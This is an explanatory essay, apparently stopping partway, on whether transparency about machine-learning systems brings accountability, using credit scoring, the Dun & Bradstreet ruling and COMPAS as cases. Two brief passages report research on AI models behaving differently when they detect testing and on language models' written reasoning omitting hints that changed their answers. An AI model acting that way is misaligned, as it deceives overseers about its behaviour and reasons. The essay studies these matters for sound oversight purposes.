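# Transparency and accountability in machine learning: does opening AI systems to public scrutiny give real oversight?

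## What opaque, transparent and accountable mean for a machine-learning system

Machine learning is a family of methods in which a computer derives a rule from past examples, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote. Banks use such rules to decide on loans, tax offices to choose whom to inspect, and some American courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The people affected can seldom find out how the rule works, and some never learn that there is one. Transparency means making information about such a system available to someone. Accountability means that those who run the system must explain and justify what they do to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Many people expect transparency to bring about accountability, and much of the argument over AI policy is about whether it does.

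The concern goes back at least to the automated scoring of consumer credit in the 1970s. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four things that weaken accountability in a computerised society: so many people build a system that nobody in particular answers for it, people come to accept software faults as unavoidable, they blame the machine, and developers decline liability. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) added a fifth, opacity. A system is opaque when outsiders cannot see its workings, cannot understand them, or both. De Laat found that firms and public bodies kept almost every aspect of their decision algorithms hidden.

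### The parts of a deployed system

A machine-learning system in daily use has at least five parts, often made by different people at different times, although people tend to speak of "the algorithm" as a single object. An outsider may know one part well and know nothing about the others.

The training code is the program that does the learning, and it sets what kind of model to fit, what counts as an error and when to stop. Much of it is standard, and the same code run on different data produces a different rule. The training data are records of past cases, such as a lender's records of earlier borrowers and whether they repaid. De Laat lists several problems with such records. The people who labelled the old cases may have been prejudiced, one group may appear too rarely, or a coarse feature such as neighbourhood may stand in for race.

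The code and data produce the weights, the numbers that determine the model's outputs. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) describes how the algorithm learns from the training data which features contribute to an outcome and how much each one counts, then applies what it has learned to new cases. The result is usually a score, so someone must also set a decision threshold, the score at which the answer changes from no to yes. Setting the threshold is a policy choice. A lender that lowers it, for example, will make more loans and have more defaults.

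A machine-learning system is used within an organisation, whose rules set which staff may override a score and who deals with complaints. Busuioc points out that public bodies mostly use algorithms to inform an official, who then decides, so an account of a decision has to cover both how the output was produced and what the official did with it. The organisation may also have bought the model from another company. The developer is then the company that built the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make or support decisions. Each may refer questions to the other.

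### One applicant, two models

Suppose that training has left a lender with this rule:

score = 2 × years at address + 3 × accounts in good standing − 4 × missed payments

The lender accepts anyone who scores 10 or more. An applicant has lived at her address for two years, has two accounts in good standing and has missed one payment. Her score is 4 + 6 − 4 = 6, and the lender refuses her.

If the lender publishes the formula and the threshold, the applicant can check the arithmetic by hand. More importantly, she can check the inputs. If the missed payment was her bank's mistake, her true score is 10 and the lender should have accepted her. She can also work out what would change the result. Two more years at the same address would bring her score to exactly 10, while one more account would bring it only to 9. And she can object to the rule itself, because someone who moved last month for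 a better job loses every point earned through long residence. She can explain that complaint to the lender, a newspaper or a judge in one sentence. The weights are the same for everybody, so what she learns about her own case also applies to other applicants, such as the fact that a missed payment takes four points off a score.

She still cannot tell from the formula alone whether the score predicts repayment, why a missed payment takes off four points instead of two, or whether the clerks quietly make exceptions for some customers who score 8.

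The lender now replaces the formula with a neural network that takes the same three inputs. A network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant and, in a common design, outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A network with two layers of 1,000 units each and a single output has 1,006,001 weights and constants, and the lender publishes them all.

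Suppose one unit computes years at address minus twice the number of missed payments, with a floor of zero. For someone with five years at the address, a first missed payment lowers the unit's output from 5 to 3. For someone with one year, it lowers the output from 1 to 0, and for someone who has just moved in, the output stays at 0. The weight on missed payments is −2 in all three cases, but the effect differs. A patient reader can still work this out for one unit. In the full network, a thousand units each feed a thousand more, and the effect of a missed payment depends on which units are at zero, which in turn depends on everything else about the applicant. No number in the published file gives that effect. De Laat observes more generally that a finished network displays all its weights, but nobody can read from them how much each input contributed. According to *Liability regimes in the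 age of AI* (2022), even a system's creators, with access to the code, the architecture, the trained parameters and all the datasets, find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine into a decision.

This point applies only to reading the weights. With the weights and the software to run them, the applicant or a helper could enter her details again without the missed payment and see whether the answer changes. For a model with three inputs, she would learn a good deal. But she would be learning from outputs, and the lender could offer the same test through a web form without publishing the weights. The result would also apply only to her and people very like her, whereas the formula covered everyone. Real models take many more inputs, and even thirty yes-or-no questions allow more than a billion combinations of answers. Lenders have other options, including after-the-fact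 explanations produced by a second method and interpretable models such as small decision trees, which *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* notes are already common in decision systems.

The Court of Justice of the European Union came to a similar view of formulas in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her poorly. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* places the central point at paragraph 59, which says that a complex mathematical formula, or a detailed description of every step, does not give a person the meaningful information to which she has a right. The Court wanted an explanation that showed her which of her data the company had used and how far different data would have changed the result. The lender's three-term formula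 comes close to showing this without further explanation, but a million weights do not.

### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studied information technology at Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity, and most later writing on the subject starts from them. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) gives a compact account of them.

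One form of opacity is deliberate secrecy. A company or state conceals the system to protect itself, and may use the concealment to deceive. The lender's formula locked in a safe is opaque only in this way. On one reading, the same is true of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that anyone with statistical training could assess its reasoning if given access, and that the obstacle is trade-secret law.

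A system can also be opaque because people lack the technical skill to understand it. If the lender publishes its formula as a computer program, most applicants still cannot understand it without training or someone to read it for them.

Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the scale and complexity of what the machine has learned. The mathematics optimises over a great many dimensions at once and does not fit what she called "the demands of human-scale reasoning". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that people competent to understand a model in principle may fail in practice because it has too many connections for anyone to go through. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) sets Burrell's division beside a shorter one by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who separates black boxes that are proprietary, and so closed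 to people without access, from those too complex for anyone to understand.

The sources of opacity call for different remedies, and writers disagree about which is hardest to treat. Besold and Uckelman thought that systems able to explain themselves could reduce the opacity caused by lack of skill and by complexity, but that secrecy was hard to remove and sometimes worth keeping. Rost holds nearly the opposite view, that a court or legislature can order a secret disclosed, but disclosure becomes less effective as systems become more capable than their overseers. The two views are compatible if they concern different kinds of difficulty, since ending secrecy is politically hard but technically trivial, while overcoming complexity is technically hard but politically trivial. Rost adds a form of opacity that Burrell did not consider, in which a model detects that someone is testing it and behaves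 differently, so that even full access to weights and training logs leaves the overseer uncertain. His ranking rests on one analyst's ratings of six governance arrangements, and he offers it as a hypothesis.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* follows the philosopher Anders Søgaard in distinguishing two kinds of opacity that arise from complexity. With inference opacity, experts cannot say why a model gives a particular output for a particular input; with training opacity, they cannot say how the data led to the model's weights. Publishing the lender's formula removes inference opacity but does not explain where the −4 came from. Because the model is so small, an expert with the code and the data could find out by fitting it again. This may fail for a large network, because slight changes in the training data, even in the order of the examples, can produce a different final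 model. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) traces the difficulty to properties that networks in training share with complex natural systems, including feedback and sensitivity to starting conditions.

### What organisations can disclose, and to whom

Calling a system transparent leaves open what the organisation discloses and to whom. De Laat insists that any demand for transparency must specify both. The lender could disclose any of seven things.

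| Item | In the lender's case | What it allows someone to check |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and purpose | A notice that a program scores loan applications | Whether there is anything to question |
| Code | The programs that fit the model and apply it | Whether the procedure matches the lender's description |
| Weights | 2, 3 and −4, or a million numbers | The arithmetic of a score; for a network, only by running it |
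| Data | Past borrowers' records and repayments | Errors, missing groups, stand-ins for race or sex |
| Test results | How well scores predicted repayment in cases kept out of training | Whether the score works |
| Outcomes | Refusal rates by group and by year | What the model and the staff together do |
| Reasons for one decision | "Your missed payment cost 4 points, and you fell 4 short" | Whether the inputs are right and an appeal is worthwhile |

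The recipients of disclosed information differ in what they know and what they can do with it. The person affected has the most at stake and often knows facts that nobody else does, such as that a missed payment on her record never happened, but she sees only her own case and cannot detect a pattern. The public includes journalists and campaigners, who can look for patterns, but also the lender's competitors. Independent experts have the skill but usually no authority. A regulator may be able to demand documents and keep them confidential, and a court can do so in the dispute before it. Refusal rates by group are therefore of little use to an applicant in her own appeal, but may be the first thing a regulator asks for. The choice of recipient is delicate for training data because publishing the records would expose the finances of every past borrower. De Laat would open whole datasets to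 oversight bodies and let individuals inspect only their own entries.

Existing disclosure arrangements differ in what they reveal and to whom. A 2003 American statute requires credit bureaus to give consumers, on request, the key factors that lowered their scores. Canada's AI Register, the subject of *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), is a public record that systems exist. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found public-sector algorithms hard to trace because documentation was scattered and governments volunteered little. The Court of Justice considered disclosure to authorities and courts in the Dun & Bradstreet case. According to CDBF, a Geneva centre for banking law, business secrecy does not exempt a company from showing the information to the authority or the court, which must then weigh the interests on each side. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* reports that outsiders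 often know little about a large language model's training data, its training process or the safeguards around the finished product. Even an auditor's access can range from sending queries to examining the weights.

### Accountability as a relation

A lender could disclose all seven items and still not be accountable to anyone. Accountability here means something narrower than general good conduct. The usual definition comes from a study of European government, Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged "to explain and to justify" its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

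Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the actor must be obliged to give its account, though the obligation may be informal. The account must go to a particular forum, so a statement to the general public does not count. Consequences must be possible, but they need not follow. Bovens held that this possibility separates being called to account from merely providing information. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still secure redress. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste, which leads parliament to press the minister and the minister to press the agency. Bovens considered transparency an important prerequisite for accountability because it may give forums the information they need, but he did not consider it sufficient because it need not involve scrutiny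 by any particular forum.

Research on algorithms has largely adopted this account, as *Accountability Capture* (2025) does in its study of record-keeping. Busuioc uses three phases, information, explanation and consequences, and insists that the actors are human, namely the companies that supply a system and the public bodies that buy and use it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, names an element that Bovens left implicit, the standards by which the forum judges. This addition is useful because a forum examining the lender's refusal rates will find it hard to say what figure would be acceptable if it has not settled whether it is judging accuracy, equal treatment or compliance with the lender's own policy.

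In *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007), an article about public institutions and development, the political scientist Jonathan Fox distinguished two kinds of each. Clear transparency is reliable information about how an institution behaves, including who is responsible for what. Opaque transparency is information that doesn't reveal how the institution behaves in practice, because the disclosure is nominal or unreliable. Soft accountability is answerability, the duty to explain oneself, and hard accountability adds sanctions. A lender's web page on its commitment to responsible AI is opaque transparency, while accurate figures on its refusal rates by group are clear transparency. Even clear transparency leads only to soft accountability. Hard accountability also requires somebody with the power to penalise the institution, since publicity by itself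 works through shame and has little effect on the shameless.

Fox was writing about governments and aid agencies, so his argument applies to lenders and AI developers by analogy. It has held up well for the institutions he wrote about. Zúñiga (2018) reviewed later research for anti-corruption practitioners in *Does more transparency improve accountability?* and reported that transparency is a precondition of accountability in some cases, and that the relationship depends on how far the two are designed to support each other.

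### From disclosure to consequence

Bovens's stages, Fox's insistence on power and Burrell's obstacles to understanding fit together into a chain of five links.

1. Someone produces the information. A secret formula already exists and only needs releasing. Refusal rates by group do not exist until somebody counts, and a network's reasons, in terms a person could use, may not exist anywhere.
2. The information reaches a forum. Secrecy breaks the chain here, and so does publication that no court, regulator or newspaper picks up.
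3. The forum understands it. Lack of skill and sheer complexity do their damage at this point. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, go so far as to deny that sharing all code and documents amounts to transparency if the relevant audience cannot understand them. Keeping availability and understanding apart, as the chain does, makes it possible to say which of them failed.
4. The forum has power over the actor. An expert who finds a fault in the lender's model can write an article about it. A regulator with the right mandate can order the lender to stop.
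5. Consequences follow. The lender reconsiders the applicant, corrects the model, pays a fine or loses customers.

Information leads to consequences only if all five links hold. If each held four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. Power matters most because real links are not independent. A forum that can compel a lender to count its refusals, hand over the figures and pay for an expert to interpret them can repair much of the chain itself. The chain can also work unseen. Bovens observed that accountability is partly a matter of prevention and anticipation. A lender that expects an inspection may correct its model beforehand, an effect that a count of fines would miss.

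The Austrian customer's case shows how the chain can fail even when the law supports her. Dun & Bradstreet gave her information, including her score, that indicated very good credit, although its actual profiling had rated her not creditworthy enough for a bill of €10 a month. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the decision to her, and the company challenged that order in court. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The ruling became final and enforceable, but the company supplied nothing more. She asked the city authorities in Vienna to enforce it, and they refused, saying Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough. She then had to go to court herself. In February 2025, more than five years after the federal court's ruling, the Court of Justice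 answered the questions raised by her action.

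## The case against using opaque methods to decide about people

For years, the Austrian customer wanted to know why Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as it did. Many lawyers and philosophers think the company owed her an explanation. Some go further and argue that nobody should rate people using a method that cannot provide one.

1. Anyone who makes a decision that seriously affects a person owes that person reasons for it.
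2. A decision-maker who relies on an opaque method cannot give those reasons.
3. So nobody should use an opaque method to make such decisions.

The conclusion follows only if "reasons" means the same thing throughout the argument. A refused applicant may want to know what the lender did with her data, what she could change before applying again, or why the lender thinks its rule is fair. A lender with an opaque model may be able to answer one of these questions but not the others.

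### The duty to give reasons

The United States Constitution bars the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law. Courts read this as a right to notice of what an agency intends and why, and to a hearing. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that automated systems undermine both. Her example is a woman in Colorado who receives food stamps and is staying temporarily with her sister. Federal law can still count her as homeless if the stay is short. A caseworker enters her details into the state's benefits software, which classes her as not homeless and sets the amount she gets.

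The woman cannot find out what went wrong. The caseworker may have misjudged her stay, or a programmer may have written the rule incorrectly. The software also included a question about whether she was a "beggar", which had no basis in federal or state policy, and the answer may have counted against her. She could dispute a factual mistake at a hearing, but the state should have put any new rule out for public comment before applying it. Citron reports that programmers changed more than nine hundred rules when they turned Colorado's policy into code. The software used no machine learning and was opaque because the state kept no record of how it reached each result.

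A hearing helps little if nobody present can read the code, and experts who can are expensive. American courts decide how elaborate a hearing must be by weighing what the person stands to lose, and how many errors the extra procedure would prevent, against its cost. Under that test, a single food-stamp case would never justify hiring an expert. Citron thinks courts miscalculate the benefit when software is involved. Each ordinary hearing costs as much as the last, but once an expert has found a fault in a program and someone has fixed it, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. Preventing a thousand $200 errors would justify paying an expert $20,000, even though preventing one would not.

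In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extend these demands to private scoring, especially credit scores. They want scoring companies to record the inferences behind each score and to offer software that shows people how changes to their records would affect their scores. Someone with a bill thirty days overdue could then see whether leaving it for another month would lower her score by 5 points or 100, and decide whether it was worth taking out an expensive payday loan to pay it. Canada already let prospective immigrants test themselves against its points system in this way.

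In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a bank that uses machine learning to screen mortgage applications. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that its program isn't given applicants' race. Yet approvals of Black applicants keep falling. Finding out why may be nearly impossible if the program is a neural network, whereas an auditor examining a decision tree might discover that it relies on applicants' earlier addresses in poor districts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that a system that takes over a social role must meet that role's requirements, which include being "transparent to inspection" and predictable. They compared predictability to the legal practice of following precedent, which sometimes preserves a poor rule but allows people to plan their lives.

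The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a right on this interest in planning. She argues that a constraint on decision-makers is a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest better than the alternatives would, and if everyone could reasonably accept the burden it imposes. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which requires that people be able to speak up for themselves when an institution makes its rules, plan their conduct around those rules, and object when someone misapplies them. This matters most when people cannot realistically avoid the institutions that have power over them. In Washington, D.C., for example, schools dismissed teachers partly on the output of a complex proprietary model, and the teachers could not find anyone to explain why.

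Vredenburgh argues that evidence of wrongdoing would not serve these people as well as an explanation. She gives the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red". Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw a possible discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not have known what to make of a "red" score. To contest the result, they would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

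Vredenburgh's right would require decision-makers to give people a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them, general knowledge of what leads to good outcomes, such as repaying a loan, and free expert help in using this information. She points to the Australian government's software for detecting welfare overpayments, which assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Once campaigners publicised this assumption, people with seasonal work could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing anything else about their own cases. A lender could meet Vredenburgh's standard with a neural network if a simpler model described the network's behaviour well enough. She would rule out opaque methods where the stakes are high, the decision imposes harms or distributes entitlements, and people have no chance to learn how to satisfy the rules. For benefits such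 as jobs, she allows vaguer explanations. Her argument therefore strongly supports a duty to give reasons, but only conditionally supports a ban on opaque methods.

Other philosophers doubt that there is such a duty. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, holds that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and would judge the systems by their outcomes. Outcomes can show that a lender turns away too many reliable borrowers, but they cannot show whether the missed payment on one applicant's file really happened, which is all she is disputing.

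### Counterfactual explanations and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

A decision-maker using an opaque method can still give some reasons, such as a counterfactual explanation, which states a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. The lender can tell its applicant that without the missed payment she would have scored 10 and it would have accepted her. A lender using a neural network could give her the same kind of answer by rerunning the network without the missed payment, even if nobody understood its weights.

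This type of explanation now has some legal standing in Europe. Before *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

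European data protection law lets a person contest a fully automated decision that seriously affects her, and the Court of Justice reasoned that she cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Giving her only a formula is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible to her, and the company cannot refuse to explain its calculations on the ground that they are too complex. The Court said that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual, a statement of how different data would have changed the result, but it did not make this form of explanation compulsory or say that it would always be sufficient.

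The phrase "actually applied" may be the hardest part of the judgment to satisfy, because a company cannot meet it by describing some other calculation. Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. The Court held that if the company's real profile of her differed from the favorable score it had sent, it had to explain why. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

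The ruling recognizes the duty to give reasons, at least for fully automated decisions, but does not ban any type of model. Even so, a company that could not explain its model would break the law by using it on people, which is a good reason to choose a model it can explain.

Counterfactuals also have weaknesses. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that several different changes may each reverse a decision, and that the most useful one to report is the one the person would find easiest, which the company does not know. If a lender told its applicant only about the two more years at her address, that would be true, but she would wait when the real problem was her bank's mistaken report of a missed payment. No counterfactual would tell her why a missed payment should take off 4 points.

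Some after-the-fact explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. These are open to a worse objection than counterfactuals that a lender gets by rerunning its own model, which are at least true of that model. Rudin argues that an imitation that agrees with the original nine times in ten gives a wrong account of one case in ten, and that if it always agreed, nobody would need the original. The imitation may also match the original's outputs for different reasons. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in American data. An imitation could reproduce most of its predictions from race alone, and would then wrongly attribute a Black defendant's prediction to his race, which the original model never used.

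### Whether a simple model would predict as well

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data that come as tables with meaningful columns, such as age, income or number of missed payments. If opaque models did predict much better than simple ones, banning them would mean more bad loans and more wrongly refused borrowers. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results exposed faults in the data, which led to much larger gains. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to build a black box and then explain it, and the interpretable models did just as well as the black boxes.

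Her theoretical argument concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A dataset is finite, so it cannot single out one best model. Suppose the best model anyone can find makes errors in 30% of cases, and allow a margin of one percentage point. Every model with an error rate of 31% or less then belongs to the Rashomon set. Very different methods often end up within such a margin while disagreeing about individual cases, which suggests that the set is large and varied. A large and varied set probably contains a simple model. To find it, one can search for the model that minimises

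share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where size might be the number of rules and λ is the price of each. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce errors by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

As Rudin acknowledges, this is an argument from likelihood. The search can be computationally very hard, and a simple model may need expert knowledge that many organisations lack. Also, if many equally accurate models disagree about individuals, some of the people whom the lender refuses would have got their loans under another model. The lender can truthfully explain how its formula led to a refusal and still be unable to explain why it chose that formula. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them, but the lender then owes people a reason for that choice too.

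Newer evidence on tabular data mostly supports her view. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared seven common machine-learning methods with seven kinds of additive model, in which each input makes its own visible contribution to the score. It found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability across twenty datasets. But *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) reported that a large pre-trained network beat earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows, so the performance gap may be reopening for some problems.

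Rudin makes two policy proposals. The stronger would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker, which suits the mixed evidence, would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A lender would then have to show how much accuracy, if any, it gained by making its decisions harder for applicants to understand.

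### COMPAS

COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, has become the standard test case for opaque methods. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven it in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge who sentenced him to six years cited a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the scientific validity of a proprietary method and that the tool took his sex into account, according to the opinion reproduced on FindLaw.

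In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him but set conditions, which the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) quotes. Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, they must name other factors that independently support the sentence, and any report that contains a score must carry a written warning of the score's limitations. These conditions are hard to reconcile. If the other factors are enough to support a sentence, the judge does not need the score to set its length. If they are not enough, the judge is relying on the score in a way the court forbade. A judge who reads the warning learns that the score may be unreliable, but not how unreliable it is for the defendant being sentenced.

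Secrecy has also made simple mistakes harder to correct. A New York parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole in 2016 after he received a high COMPAS score. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler reported in the *New York Times* the following year that he had found a wrong answer on his form, but could not show how much it mattered without knowing how COMPAS weighted the answers. Such errors are probably common. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. For 130 entries with independent errors, the figure is 73%.

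Rudin's alternative to COMPAS predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences; otherwise it predicts none. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in under a minute from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and they were about as accurate there as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found similar accuracy in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) with a formula that used only age and number of prior convictions. The comparison covers one county, and it counts arrests, which are an imperfect record of crimes. Still, anyone reading the rules can see that they predict an arrest for every man of 19, even one with no record, whereas a score of 8 out of 10 would hide this. A defence lawyer can therefore object to it in open court.

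Like Rost, Rudin thinks COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, and she notes that experts designed it by hand. COMPAS is therefore stronger evidence against secrecy than against complex models.

The best-known dispute over COMPAS is about race. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County. Its article *Machine Bias* reported that 61% of those whom COMPAS deemed likely to reoffend were arrested again within two years. A blog post the next day, mathbabe's *propublica report recidivism risk models are racist* (2016), highlighted the finding that caused the outcry, which was that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly classed 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, replied that ProPublica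 had used faulty statistics and had not shown the tool to be biased. Defenders of COMPAS could also cite ProPublica's own account of its method, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), which found that predictions of reoffending came true about equally often for both groups, 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

Both sets of figures can be right. For example, police might rearrest 500 people in one group of 1,000 and 300 in another. A tool might flag 60% of the people who are rearrested in each group, and be right about 60% of everyone it flags. In the first group it would flag 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 500 who are not rearrested. In the second it would flag 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17% of the 700 who are not rearrested. In 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon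 Kleinberg and colleagues, proved that no imperfect tool can equalise all these rates when the groups have different rates of rearrest. Someone has to choose which rate matters most. Publishing the COMPAS formula would not settle that choice, and ProPublica revealed the gap without needing the formula.

The formula does matter to another part of the dispute, whether COMPAS treats a Black and a white defendant differently when their ages and records are the same. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores and concluded that race made a difference. Rudin objects that COMPAS does not seem to have the straight-line form that ProPublica assumed, so the apparent effect of race may come from a poor fit. Anyone with the formula and the defendants' answers to the COMPAS questionnaire could check, but researchers lacked these and argued over reconstructions. Ferrara (2026) writes in *Statistical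 and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that standard audits of black boxes often confuse unjustified bias with the influence of legitimate factors. He offers a statistical test that separates the two without access to the scoring formula, but the test still requires the inputs, and ProPublica did not have the defendants' answers.

### Where no simple substitute exists

Rudin's argument is about finding a rule that predicts one outcome from a table of data. It is considerably weaker when the input is raw text, pictures or sound. She accepts that deep networks have major advantages there, but she also describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and loses little accuracy.

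Language models are harder still to replace with simple rules. An asylum file, for example, has no short list of columns to put into a rule, and often no later outcome shows which assessments were right. Without outcomes, researchers can't measure error rates, so they can't identify a Rashomon set to search. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that people could trace how the models carried out a few simple tasks. Making the models easier to understand made them less capable, so for language the trade-off that Rudin calls a myth has so far proved real. The method also had not scaled beyond very small models.

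A language model can write out reasons for its answer, but these are also output and may not describe what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. The written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. Such reasons would fail the standard of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling because they may not reflect the procedure actually applied.

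None of this refutes the ethical argument, which does not depend on a simple model being available, but following it has greater drawbacks when there isn't one. Someone who believes that asylum seekers are owed real reasons can still say that no language model should decide their claims, and accept slower decisions. Simpler cases allow a compromise. A lender could use a language model to extract three facts from an applicant's letters and then apply its own published formula to them. The extraction would remain opaque, but the applicant could check the three facts herself.

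### Medicines and human judges

The philosopher Alex John London uses medicine to dispute the demand for reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that it is still uncertain how lithium affects mood. Medical theories have often been wrong, so a plausible mechanism is poor evidence that a treatment helps. Careful testing justifies prescribing it. London would apply the same standard to diagnostic software, and would not give up accuracy to get an explanation. His argument is persuasive in the case of a patient with a suspicious scan, because she mainly wants the diagnosis to be right.

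London accepts opaque methods only if they have been tested, and many systems that decide about people would fail that condition. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the Loomis court itself noted that Wisconsin had not tested and calibrated COMPAS for its own population. Testing can also miss a model that is right for the wrong reason. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. Such a model can look accurate in testing but become less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment.

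The deeper difference is that a doctor and patient want the same thing, whereas a lender and a refused applicant do not, and neither do a court and the person it sends to prison. A drug that works helps the patient, but a credit score that works helps the lender, even if it misjudges a reliable borrower and she is refused a loan. Telling her that the score is accurate on average explains why the lender uses it but gives her no grounds to contest her own refusal. London's argument is therefore much stronger for diagnosis than for lending or sentencing.

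John Zerilli and colleagues raise a different objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They argue that human decision-makers are opaque too. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and psychologists have found that people's accounts of their own choices are often unreliable. Yet we accept written reasons from judges, who cite facts and principles without describing what their neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that demanding more of a machine is a double standard, and that we should ask it for the same general kind of explanation.

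Vredenburgh can accept much of this. The right she defends applies to any powerful institution, including those that don't use computers, such as Kafka's courts. Officials who give no reasons or false ones deserve criticism, but their conduct doesn't justify anyone else doing the same. A judge's reasons are useful even when they leave out what really moved her, because they commit her to a principle that an appeal court can examine and later defendants can cite to her. A lender's after-the-fact explanation doesn't bind the lender unless the law says it does.

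A fault in a widely used model can also harm far more people than one prejudiced loan officer can, so it seems reasonable to hold the model to a higher standard. But the model is easier to test on a large scale. An investigator can run it on ten thousand files, change one detail in each and count how often the answer changes, which she cannot do with a loan officer.

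## The case for opening systems to the public

The argument against opaque methods concerns what kind of model may make decisions about people, which is a separate question from who may examine the model. Someone can therefore accept that argument and reject the argument for publication, or the reverse. For example, a lender can keep a simple formula secret, or publish a neural network that its applicants cannot follow.

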